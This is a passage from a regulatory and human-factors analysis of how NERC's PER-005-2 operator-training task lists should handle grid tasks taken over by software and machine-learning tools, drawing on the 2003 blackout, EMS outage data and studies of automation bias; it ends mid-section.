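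Operators have an easier job in the opposite case, when some measurements are missing but the programs still solve. The state estimator can estimate many of the missing values, and operators can telephone for the rest. If operators lose all measurements and programs, they turn to the reliability coordinator and neighbouring companies, and warn local staff that they may have to go to critical substations. NERC calls people sent to read out the instruments there "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally transmit the readings.

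Each of these is a fallback task of the kind missing from the 2007 list. A fallback need not be the old manual method. When a state estimator fails, the operator needs to know whom to call, which saved study is close enough to the present situation, and how to tell when it no longer is, rather than how to solve the estimator's equations on paper.

TOP-001-6 requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment capabilities. It also requires them to notify the reliability coordinator and other affected companies of all planned outages of these capabilities, and of unplanned outages lasting 30 minutes or more.

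### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Trees touching power lines in Ohio started the final sequence of failures, but operators in two control rooms had already lost the tools that would have shown them how serious the situation was.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the first problem occurred at MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the cascade began. At about 12:15 MISO's state estimator produced a solution with too large an error, because the model showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, and by 13:07 had good results from both the estimator and contingency analysis. The analyst then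 forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running. When they restored the trigger, the estimator again failed to solve, because the model did not reflect that another company's line had tripped at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. They learned that it was out after calling PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, at about 15:29. Contingency analysis solved again at 15:41, after a gap of 154 minutes. Under today's duty to make an assessment every half hour, a company would have had to make about five by other means in that time.

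FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at 14:14. Its operators kept receiving measurements, but nothing sounded or flashed when equipment had problems. One server failed at 14:41 and another at 14:54. Computer staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it because all the expected processes were running. The alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the operators. By 15:41 FirstEnergy had lost three major lines. The Task Force found that no operator told the computer staff the alarms were not working until 15:42. Another line tripped at about 16:06, and the cascade spread beyond control.

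NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the operators partly responsible for failing to recognise that the alarm processor had stopped. It puts the delay at more than 90 minutes, slightly longer than the Task Force's times imply. The absence of alarms should have been suspicious, since routine ones keep arriving on an ordinary afternoon. But an absence is hard to notice, and telephone calls about line trips conflicted with screens on which nothing appeared to be wrong.

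The NERC investigators also found that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO that it had lost a critical function. The notification rule in TOP-001-6 now covers such a loss once somebody has noticed it, and a separate standard, TOP-010-1(i), requires companies to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed. The generic list of 2007, written four years after the blackout, had several entries on responding to alarms and a general one on monitoring control-centre systems, but none on warning others of such a loss or checking that the alarms still worked.

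### How often the software fails

EMS failures are uncommon in any one control room but frequent across the continent. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 EMS events in 2024 that were serious enough for NERC to categorise, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, the company completely lost its ability to monitor or control the grid. Ten involved the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

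Software problems were the largest cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. Some of the causes in 2024 were mundane, such as an expired licence for a link between two control centres and a setting entered wrongly while replacing a clock. The losses of state estimation and contingency analysis came mainly from companies' models of their neighbours' networks, a problem similar to MISO's. Many companies have enlarged these models to detect problems further away.

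NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* reports 521 EMS events from October 2013 to April 2019, or roughly 93 a year. For 2020 to 2024, NERC reports 231 events longer than 30 minutes, or 46 a year. The rate seems to have halved, but the counts may use different thresholds.

From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes, more than twice the interval allowed between assessments, and availability was 99.992 percent. A typical system was therefore out for about 42 minutes a year, equivalent to one average-length outage every 22 months. If five crews share the hours equally, a given operator would be on duty for one about every nine years. This estimate is rough and leaves out brief failures, but it shows why operators need to practice fallback tasks in a simulator. Cassiadoro and colleagues wrote more generally that operators may go a whole career without performing some high-impact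 tasks, yet must remain able to do them.

### Errors that look like normal operation

These outage figures count how often a function was lost. They don't measure how often a tool kept running but gave a wrong answer, which is the failure companies should worry about most with a machine-learning model.

The older tools give some help in detecting their own errors. When a state estimator's model doesn't fit the readings, the mismatch grows or the program fails to solve, as MISO's did. If generation control moves power plants' output in the wrong direction, the frequency and the flows to neighbouring areas soon show it. Deciding when to stop trusting these tools still takes judgment. ReliabilityFirst's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation on a joint paper with FERC, asks companies how they identify stale data, how they tell a data problem from a model problem, and when they can no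 longer rely on the estimator's solution.

A learned model usually produces an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a tool learned to relieve overloads when each megawatt from generator B took 0.2 megawatts off the line. A new line then opens nearby, and the effect drops to 0.05. The software is running normally and the measurements are correct, but the tool still recommends moving 100 megawatts from A to B, on time and in the usual format. The shift now relieves only 100 × (0.4 + 0.05) = 45 megawatts, which leaves the overloaded line at 1,005 megawatts, still over its limit.

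An operator could catch this error by running the proposed shift through an ordinary power-flow study before accepting it. State estimation and the programs that depend on it therefore become more important after the new tool arrives, because they provide the independent check. But the check takes time while the line is overloaded, and it works only for recommendations whose physical effects the study can calculate.

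It would not help with a learned tool that decides which alarms operators see. If such a tool wrongly hid the alarm for a tripped line, the operators would be in much the same position as FirstEnergy's, with no alarm and no recommendation to check. The kind of monitor TOP-010-1(i) requires might not detect a problem, because the alarm processor would still be running. Routine alarms would also still arrive, so the operators would not have the clue that FirstEnergy's operators missed, which was that alarms had stopped.

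## Whether a task done by a tool stays on the list

PER-005-2 requires a company to list tasks and to check the people assigned to them, but it has no provision for a task that software has taken over from people. Version 1 was more explicit about whose tasks belonged on the list. If NERC removed that wording on purpose, version 2 might cover work that no person does.

### How the wording changed

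In version 1, NERC limited the list to tasks that system operators perform. In version 2, it removed that wording and added a requirement for a documented method.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | "company-specific reliability-related tasks performed by its System Operators" | "company-specific Real-time reliability-related tasks based on a defined and documented methodology" |
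| Whom the company must verify | Each system operator, on "each assigned task" | Personnel "assigned to perform each of the" listed tasks |
| Whom it must verify after a task changes | Each system operator | Each of its system operators, and certain staff of transmission owners |
| Stated purpose | Operators are competent to perform the tasks | Staff receive training under a systematic approach |

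The new list requirement, read alone, could include a task that only software performs. The verification requirement covers only people assigned to a task, so a company might keep such a task on its list without assigning anyone to it or verifying anyone.

The part about changed tasks omits the word "assigned" and covers each of the company's system operators. Read literally, it would require a company that rewrites a task because of a new tool to verify every system operator's ability to do it, including those who never will. That reading is probably too broad, because NERC's description of the evidence refers only to "applicable personnel".

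### What the drafters intended

The drafters probably deleted "performed by its System Operators" so that the requirement could also cover transmission owners' local control-room staff, who are not system operators under NERC's definition. NERC first extended the list requirement to transmission owners in the first draft, dated July 2013. The explanatory notes in that draft cover this extension and a change from "annual" to "each calendar year", but not the deleted phrase. NERC's *Project 2010-01 Operations Personnel Training PER-005-2 Mapping Document* (2013) sets the old and new requirements side by side, also without explaining the deletion.

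The drafters later moved the transmission owners' staff into a separate requirement and could then have restored the phrase, but they didn't. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013), however, the drafting team described its wording changes as editorial, made so that the standard would use one term for these tasks throughout. NERC's September 2013 draft also still defined operations support personnel as people who support tasks "performed by System Operators", so the team had not changed its mind about who performs them.

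The best evidence is *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014), in which NERC told its regulator that the changes to the list requirement were "non-substantive" and described the list as covering all the tasks that system operators perform. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) found that version 2 widened the training rules by adding personnel, and did not mention a wider range of tasks. A company should therefore read the requirement as if the old phrase were still there.

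Restoring the phrase doesn't settle what counts as performing a task when software does some or all of it. None of NERC's petition, its summary of comments or FERC's order addresses this, and the text of PER-005-2 as adopted lists no formal interpretations. No later NERC interpretation, compliance guidance or FERC order on the question has turned up, but a company should check NERC's audit worksheet and current list of guidance before relying on its own reading. When companies asked how to identify their operations support personnel, FERC told them to use reasonable discretion and to consult NERC or their regional body if uncertain. A company unsure how to treat a tool could also ask NERC or its regional body.

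### The case for removing the task

Suppose a tool relieves overloads by moving output from generator A to generator B without operator approval. The operators no longer choose the generators or send the instructions, so they appear to have stopped performing the task. The task therefore comes off the list, which covers what operators perform. Keeping it would achieve little anyway, since the company has no one assigned to the task whom it could verify.

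Removing these tasks also fits a systematic approach to training, which FERC described as training "directly related to the needs of the position in question". Training operators in tasks they don't do leaves less time to train them in the rest of their work. If tools take over 15 tasks and each needs two hours of refresher training a year, every operator spends 30 hours on them. That is more than a third of the training time if an operator has 80 hours a year, and the hours might be more useful for simulator practice in restoring the grid after a blackout. Control rooms have dropped skills before, such as using slide rules for economic dispatch.

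NERC already exempts some people who only pass decisions on. Under PER-005-2, a generation company must train staff at a central dispatch centre who turn the grid operator's orders into instructions for individual plants, but it need not train those who relay the orders unchanged. In an example NERC quoted from FERC, a balancing authority asks a dispatch centre for 300 megawatts, and the staff who decide which of the centre's generators will supply them need the training. If the requirement depends on who makes the decision, an operator whose tool makes the decisions might need little more training than a dispatcher who relays orders.

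The comparison fails on one important point, because a trained operator elsewhere has already decided that an order makes sense before a dispatcher relays it, whereas a tool may decide without any trained person's judgment.

The argument about assignment also has a weakness, because the company decides who is assigned to each task. If a task came off the list whenever nobody was assigned to it, a company could shorten its list by installing software and amending a few job descriptions. It would not have to check first whether its operators could cope without the software.

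### The case for keeping it

A company still has its duties under NERC's standards after it gives the work to software. The requirement to assess the grid every half hour, for example, has no exception for a failed program. If a tool doesn't relieve an overloaded line, the company's operators will have to deal with it.

If operators would have to relieve an overload themselves when the tool is down, doing so is still their task, even if they haven't relieved one by hand for two years. The list must include emergency tasks, and most operators perform some of those only in a simulator, so a task doesn't have to be frequent to belong on the list.

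NERC's definition of a system operator also supports this view, since it includes anyone who "directs the operation" of the grid. In a passage that NERC quoted in its petition, FERC pointed out that PJM and the New York and New England grid operators issue instructions that other companies' local control centres carry out. The training rules still covered the staff who give the instructions, even though others execute them. FERC was concerned that the rules left out the local staff, and it ordered NERC to add them. An operator who sets a tool's limits, lets it run and can stop it is arguably directing it in a similar way.

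A duty on the company doesn't automatically create a task for its operators. For example, the company has to maintain its protective equipment and keep its software secure, but other staff do that work.

Keeping the old entry unchanged may also do little to preserve operators' ability to do the task unaided. Under NERC's sample statement, the operator must implement the correct procedure and bring the loading back within limits. With an advisory tool running, an operator could meet that requirement by accepting the recommended shift from A to B.

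### The case for replacing it

A third approach is to treat the tool as changing the operators' job and list their new tasks, which are to watch the tool, judge what it proposes or does and, when necessary, stop it or do the work without it. The company would replace the single entry for relieving overloads with these supervisory and fallback tasks. The industry has some experience of this, because NERC's abandoned generic list described work with automatic generation control in roughly these terms.

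The version 2 drafting team gave this approach some indirect support. The old definition of a system operator referred to someone who monitors and controls the electric system. Some companies wanted those words back, but according to NERC's summary, the team replied that "operates" in the new definition already includes monitoring and controlling. The team described operators as constantly monitoring the grid and reacting to changes. If monitoring is part of operating, then watching a tool that moves generation can be an operator's task in its own right.

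After the 2003 blackout, according to FERC's *RM09-25-000 JUST for Final Rule*, the US-Canadian task force urged NERC to require training for operators, computer staff and their supervisors to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". FirstEnergy's frozen alarms were an obvious example. The recommendation isn't binding, and PER-005-2 doesn't state such a requirement in those words, but a company that lists supervisory tasks would be doing what the task force asked.

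The definition provides weaker support than it seems to. The drafting team was deciding which people count as system operators and wasn't considering how they work with software. It also thought "monitor and control" was ambiguous, and an entry that only requires an operator to monitor a tool would be ambiguous in the same way.

A company can also remove a task by accident when it means to replace it. If it lists the task of supervising the tool but forgets the fallback of doing the work without it, operators will learn to recognise a bad recommendation but not what to do instead. This is most likely with a reliable tool, because nobody has recently had to work without it.

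### Uncertified staff at the operator's desk

NERC has addressed a similar problem with trainees who lack a NERC certificate but often do real control-room work, such as preparing instructions or adjusting schedules. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators, and classes any failure to do so as severe. A footnote lets uncertified personnel perform reliability-related tasks at such a position only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed there, who "has ultimate responsibility for the performance of the reliability-related tasks".

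Under this footnote, the tasks belong to the operating position, whoever does the work. Suppose a trainee chooses the shift from A to B and types the instruction while a certified operator watches. The certified operator is still responsible for the result and needs the same knowledge to recognise a bad choice, so it would be odd to remove the task from that operator's training just because the trainee now does it.

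NERC relied on the footnote when it explained the new definition of a system operator to FERC. It argued that people who perform certain tasks under a certified operator's direct supervision should not count as "operating" the grid. NERC therefore already distinguished carrying out a task from operating the grid. If the same distinction were applied to a tool, the software would carry out the shift, but the person at the desk would be operating the grid.

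The analogy counts against removing a task merely because something else now does it. It supports both of the other approaches, since the certified operator has to answer for the task and also supervise it, and supervising a task takes different skills from doing it.

But the footnote is about personnel, not software. It also belongs to a standard on certificates, which doesn't require a company to check operators task by task. NERC has not extended it to tools in any of these documents. If it applied literally, a company would need direct supervision of every reliability-related task that software performs. Companies would have struggled to meet that requirement for automatic generation control from the beginning, because a program that sends signals every four seconds sends 900 an hour, and no operator reviews each one.

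A trainee is also easier to supervise, because the trainee works at human speed, can explain a choice when asked, and will usually hesitate over something unfamiliar, which a learned model may not do. The analogy therefore works best when the tool waits for a person, and it weakens as the time to intervene gets shorter. It is a good reason to think that the operator keeps the responsibility, but it isn't a guide to how the operator should supervise the tool.

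### Four ways of sharing the work

The three approaches give different lists depending on how much the person can still do. The table applies the approaches to a tool that relieves overloads, except in the last row, which covers a scheme that prevents overloads.

| | Remove the task | Keep it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice a person must approve | At most, the search for a remedy comes off | Relieve the overload | Judge the recommendation; relieve the overload without the tool |
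| Automatic action a person can veto | Comes off, unless a veto counts as performing it | Relieve the overload | Judge the action before it happens; relieve the overload after a veto |
| Automatic action with a manual fallback | Comes off | Relieve the overload | Notice errors; stop the tool; relieve the overload by hand |
| Action too fast for any person | Comes off, if it was ever listed | Stays, though nobody could demonstrate it | Check that the scheme is working; run the grid safely without it; respond after it acts |

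**Advice a person must approve.** ERCOT describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations to help them decide faster. The operator still makes the change to the grid, so even someone who favours removing tasks done by tools should leave the main task on the list. The dispute is about the search for a remedy. A company that lists the search separately could argue that the tool now does it, but the comparison with a trainee suggests otherwise. The company should keep the whole task and add the work of judging recommendations.

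**Automatic action a person can veto**

Suppose the tool announces the shift from A to B, waits two minutes and then sends the instructions unless the operator objects. The operator has a real veto only if two minutes is enough time to check the proposal. If a power-flow study takes three minutes, the operator has to decide before seeing the result, and the company should treat the tool as fully automatic.

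An operator's silence is also poor evidence of skill, because the log of an unopposed action looks the same whether the operator checked it carefully or was on the telephone. To verify the skill, an assessor would need to see the operator do something, such as reject a deliberately bad proposal in a simulator. After a veto, the line is still overloaded, and the operator must quickly find a different remedy. A company that gives its operators a veto therefore has to keep the original task on its list as a fallback.

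**Automatic action with a manual fallback.** The tool acts without warning, but the operator can switch it off and take over. Automatic generation control is the established example. Operators no longer do the routine work, so it makes little sense to train them as if they did it all day. They still have to notice when the tool is wrong, stop it and do the job themselves.

The fallback task may need a different standard from the one the tool meets. An operator telephoning power plants cannot correct the balance between supply and demand every few seconds, so every operator would fail the tool's standard. The company should instead base the standard on what a person must achieve to keep the grid within its limits until the tool is working again. For generation control, that might mean bringing the balance back within a set range in a set number of minutes.

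Some automatic schemes respond to a failure within a fraction of a second, for example by disconnecting a generator when a particular line trips. Operators never did this work by hand and couldn't take it over, because no person can act that fast.

But they can prepare for the scheme's absence. Before the failure in the opening case, one line carries 800 megawatts and its neighbour carries 500. Suppose the limit of 1,000 prevents instability, so operators have no time to correct a violation. If the neighbour fails, half its flow moves to the remaining line, which then carries 1,050. A scheme that instantly disconnects 200 megawatts at generator A takes 200 × 0.4 = 80 megawatts off that line, leaving 970 if the replacement power has no effect on it. When the scheme is out of service, the operator has to act before anything fails. Shifting 100 megawatts from A to B lowers the line's flow to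 740, assuming the shift has its usual effect and doesn't change the neighbour's flow. If the neighbour then failed, the line would carry 740 + 250 = 990.

The operator's task is therefore to know whether the scheme is working and to run the grid more cautiously when it isn't. After the scheme acts, the operator also has to replace the lost generation and prepare for the next failure.

The simulator requirement in PER-005-2 is relevant here because it covers companies with protection systems for limits of this kind. NERC evidently did not think that automatic protection made operator training unnecessary. But the provision governs how companies deliver emergency training and doesn't require them to train operators on the protection systems themselves.

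### A rule for deciding

Replacing the original task gives the most sensible list in the last three cases. In the first, the company keeps the original task and adds to it. One rule can cover all four cases, but it is an inference from them and from NERC's and FERC's documents, and neither body has adopted it.

1. Write down the result that the task produces, without mentioning the tool. Remove the task if the company's operators no longer have any part in producing that result, even when the tool fails.
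2. If an operator can approve, reject, adjust or stop what the tool does, list that work as a supervisory task.
3. Assume that the tool is unavailable or wrong. If operators would then have to produce the result, keep it on the list as a fallback task, with a method and standard that people can meet.
4. If no person could produce the result in time, list what operators do to prepare for the tool's absence and to deal with the consequences of its actions.
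5. Take the original entry off only when the tasks from steps 2 to 4 are on the list and each has somebody assigned to it.

Under the rule, the list keeps the results operators must achieve rather than the old methods of achieving them. If the economic dispatch program fails, operators still have to supply enough power without overloading any lines, so that task stays. They don't have to find the exact cheapest mix of generation, so calculating it by slide rule can come off the list. If a transmission operator has agreed to rely on its reliability coordinator's studies during a software failure, its fallback task is to obtain those studies and act on them. A tool that only helps market staff check prices, like the one ERCOT was developing, adds no task to the list unless system operators have to respond to what it finds.

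Step 3 is the most open to dispute. A company might plan to switch to a second tool when the first one fails, and conclude that its operators will never have to relieve an overload unaided. That conclusion is reasonable if the two tools are independent. If both were trained on the same data or depend on the same state estimator, one fault could make both fail or give wrong results, and the operators would have to relieve the overload themselves. The company should check what the two tools have in common before it drops the manual task.

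The rule also makes the list longer. Suppose a company has 60 tasks, a tool takes over six of them, and each of the six becomes one supervisory and one fallback task. The list grows to 66, and verifying 20 operators on the 12 new entries takes 240 checks. The company can reduce this number by combining supervisory tasks that need the same skill, but it cannot avoid all of the extra work. Leaving out the new tasks would save training time, but the company could then have no one able to check the tool or take over when it fails.

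An auditor would probably find it hard to fault a company for removing a task under a clearly documented method if the tool did all the work and operators had no role when it failed. The removal would be much harder to defend if operators had to take over under the company's own emergency plan, because the plan would be evidence that this was one of their emergency tasks.

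## Experiments on people who supervise automated tools

If a company lists supervisory tasks separately, it has to train its operators on them and verify that they can do them. That extra work is worthwhile only if supervising a tool is a separate ability from doing the task unaided. If every operator who can relieve an overload unaided can also spot a bad recommendation for relieving one, listing the original task is enough.

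A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would measure how well operators relieve overloads by hand, then give them a tool that is usually right, insert some bad recommendations, and finally switch the tool off. If the operators who did best by hand also caught the most errors and recovered fastest, supervision would probably not need its own line on the task list. None of the experiments described here compares manual skill with supervision in this way, so the evidence is indirect.

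### Taking over when the automation fails

People often struggle to resume a task that a machine has been doing for them. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses specialists' knowledge to solve problems, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. The system then failed, and the researchers measured how long participants took to decide without it.

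Decisions slowed most where people had low situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening, what it meant and what would probably come next. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working through the problem to watching the system do it.

A grid operator could have the same difficulty. After approving shifts of output from generator A to generator B all afternoon, the operator still knows how to relieve an overload. But when the tool stops, the operator may not know that B is already close to its maximum output, and will have to find out while the line is overloaded.

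Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of work were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation was higher if the machine did more of a given stage or also took on a later one.

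For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how far the two rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three conditions: working by hand, working with a tool that advises, and working with a tool that acts. If people recover worse with each increase in automation, all three pairs of conditions are in the opposite order and tau is −1. If only two pairs are in the opposite order, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33.

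| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked but hurt their performance once it failed. However, only five of the nine experiments on failure found worse performance with more automation, and the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the stronger effects on performance after failure, with a tau of −0.84.

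The loss seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Contingency analysis is on the safer side of that line because it predicts an overload and leaves the remedy to the operator. A tool that recommends moving 100 megawatts from A to B is on the other side, even though the operator still has to approve the shift. In the six experiments that compared the two sides, tau for performance after failure was −0.90. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured performance after failure, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

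The participants were also unlike grid operators. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and one used air force staff who were new to the task. The other three used expert pilots, air traffic controllers or drone operators. None of the experiments gave people practice with failures during training, although earlier research had found that such practice affects how people work with automation. The results therefore can't show how much of the loss such practice would prevent.

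Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a complex workplace. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should study them directly and derive principles from what they find. This is a good reason not to assume that the effect would be the same size in a control room as in experiments on students. A control room has several people, telephones and other displays, any of which might help an operator catch up, but the operator also has far more to catch up on.

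These results are mainly relevant to fallback tasks. People who had practised a task still tended to do it worse when they had to take over from a machine. A test in which the operator relieves an overload with the tool off from the start would not measure this difficulty.

### Accepting bad advice

Supervising a tool also involves noticing its errors while it is running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on wrong advice.

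The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Neither factor has much to do with how well someone knows the task. An operator who understands power flows well might likewise skip a study that would expose a bad recommendation, because the study takes three minutes to run and the line is already overloaded.

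The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

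This comparison between experts and people paid by the task is probably the best evidence that knowing the original task enables people to supervise a tool that does it. System operators are also experts, and they are accountable for the result. But the survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, since people paid by the task have little reason to review each suggestion carefully. The experts had both more knowledge and more reason to check, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

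Errors may also be much rarer in a working control room than in an experiment. If a tool makes ten recommendations per shift and one in 500 is bad, an operator will see a bad one about once every 50 shifts. An expert who checks carefully in a one-hour test may no longer do so after 49 shifts without an error.

### Grid operators working with machine-learning advice

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool, GridOptions, recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It shows operators several strategies with the evidence for and against each, so that they have to compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single one.

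In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time. Each operator worked through 11 small steps, and all eight finished. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two needed help more often. The operators knew how to manage congestion but still had gaps in their knowledge of the tool, which were easy to fill.

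The researchers then recorded three of the eight as they worked more freely. The three went through almost the same sequence of steps, except that they sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which equipment to switch, because they already knew. Skipping it saves time when the tool is right but could let an error in the switching actions through. The three rated their workload at zero and the tool's usability at about 92 out of 100, but Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first test.

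GridOptions gave no poor solutions during the test, and the operators made few mistakes. The study therefore has no figures on how often operators catch bad advice or how long they take to recover. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing both in future.

For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos returned to TenneT's control room and asked senior and regional operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how predictable the grid was. The researchers used this finding to design new ways of working with the tool. After an unplanned outage, for instance, the operator would restrict the tool's search to one region and less than five minutes, then choose among the results. The researchers have not yet tested these designs with bad advice from the tool.

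The manual task has no equivalent to setting those restrictions. If the operator draws the region too narrowly, the search may leave out the generator that would have relieved the line best. A test of relieving overloads by hand wouldn't show whether an operator can set the restrictions well.

AI4REALNET, the EU-funded project behind the 2025 study, has designed 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures for further tests, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Its software can simulate failures and cyberattacks, and its protocols for tests with people cover workload, trust and user experience.

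### An engineer who rejected the tool's advice

An older American experiment did include poor advice, but it had only one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which has a simulated control room. The tool, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend remedies for problems that contingency analysis had predicted. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate and experience of real-time control-room operation. The paper doesn't mention a NERC certificate.

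*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who worked through seven scenarios with and without a tool called ACAT. The researchers report that the tool recommended cutting off customers too often and failed to suggest common remedies such as switching lines or starting idle power plants. The engineer resolved every scenario without cutting off customers, but the researchers did not count how many bad recommendations he received and rejected, or measure how long he took to recover from them.

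The experienced operator could reject the advice because he knew the original job, including what to try before cutting off customers. That knowledge seems to have been enough to catch the error in this case, although repeated proposals for blackouts are easier to recognize as errors than the choice of a slightly wrong generator.

The engineer was less successful at recognising useful advice. In one scenario, the loss of a major line overloaded several others. He solved it first with ACAT and on another day without it. The researchers penalised each solution according to how much it changed the grid, and the penalty was 491 with ACAT and 568 without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that the tool had helped him, yet he trusted it less than the written procedures. His knowledge of the job didn't ensure that he would accept the tool's good recommendations, which is part of supervising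 it.

He also said that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than carrying out a solution without it. One reason was that the tool identified locations by their numbers in the network model, while operators know substations by name. In a scenario with a failed transformer, he took 468 seconds without the tool and 918 with it, even though he had already solved the same problem once. He was faster with the tool in another scenario, and the difference across all scenarios was not statistically significant.

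One of his own decisions also went wrong. With ACAT available, he used the simulator's study mode to find a set of actions that corrected every violation. He skipped one when carrying them out because he was confident that fewer would be enough, and some equipment stayed outside its limits. Operators who depart from a tool's recommendation could make the same mistake, so they need to check the actions they choose instead as carefully as the recommendation.

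### Whether better explanations would be enough

Operators who know the original task might not need separate training if the tool explained each recommendation and gave a warning when it was unreliable. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that trustworthy, explainable AI will help operators and AI systems work together smoothly and make better decisions.

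Better displays could replace some operator training. Operators shouldn't need training to translate ACAT's location numbers when its developers could display substation names. If a tool listed the remedies it had evaluated, an operator could also see at once that it had left out an idle power plant.

But an explanation can repeat the error it is supposed to expose. In the earlier example, the tool still recommends the shift from A to B after a new line has weakened its effect. Its explanation gives the expected relief as 60 megawatts, which is clear and accurately describes the tool's calculation, but the true figure is 45. To catch the error, the operator has to know about the new line and suspect that the tool's training data predates it. The tool may give no warning, because nothing in its calculation looks unusual.

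The experiments give the objection limited support. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that ACAT's recommendations themselves had to improve. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display affected how people coped with failures, but they had too few experiments to rule out an effect.

One remedy in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is to help people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. PNNL has designed training for this. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), a presentation on the laboratory's simulated control room, describes an exercise in which people sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn what its mistakes have in common. An operator could do the same with a tool's past recommendations and might notice that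 the bad ones followed changes to the network. Operators don't learn such patterns from knowing how to relieve an overload, and they may not learn them from an explanation of a single recommendation.

### Confidence and the shortage of certified operators

In a NERC survey of 47 industry respondents, 47 percent (about 22 people) disagreed or strongly disagreed that they would know when a tool was not working properly or gave a bad answer. These are self-assessments, and respondents might do better or worse in a test than they expect. Still, the result gives a company little reason to assume that people can recognize these failures just because they do the job.

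None of the studies described here reports testing NERC-certified system operators on bad machine-learning advice. TenneT's operators, who do the equivalent job outside NERC's territory, didn't face bad advice. Fallon describes simulator training with operators from four utilities. PNNL encouraged participation by offering credit hours for NERC certification, so many of the operators were probably certified. The trainer rated their situation awareness from 1 to 5, but the exercise did not test how they supervised an AI tool.

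PNNL's newer training could provide a way to measure that. Its researchers plan to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. One score is:

content accuracy = correct steps ÷ (correct steps + extra steps + missing steps)

Suppose the best response to a recommendation uses five displays, including a power-flow study. An operator who opens four of them and one irrelevant display scores 4 ÷ (4 correct + 1 missed + 1 irrelevant), or 0.67. A second score measures whether the correct steps came in the right order. If the missed display is the power-flow study, the record also shows that the operator accepted the recommendation without checking it, even if the recommendation was good.

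A company with a simulator could run the missing experiment on its own staff. It would score each operator on relieving overloads by hand, then on catching a bad recommendation, and see whether the same people did well at both. The results would be rough with so few people. If 15 of 20 operators caught the error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent, around the observed 75 percent. Giving each operator several bad recommendations would provide more data, but operators who expect errors will look harder for them than on an ordinary shift.

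## Writing down the work of supervising, checking and overriding a tool

An operator who knows how to relieve an overload may still accept a tool's bad recommendation for relieving one. To train operators to catch bad recommendations, a company first has to describe the work, and "supervise the tool" is too vague. A trainer wouldn't know what to teach, and an assessor watching an operator look at a screen couldn't tell whether the operator was supervising the tool.

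For a task that a tool has partly taken over, five steps should be enough:

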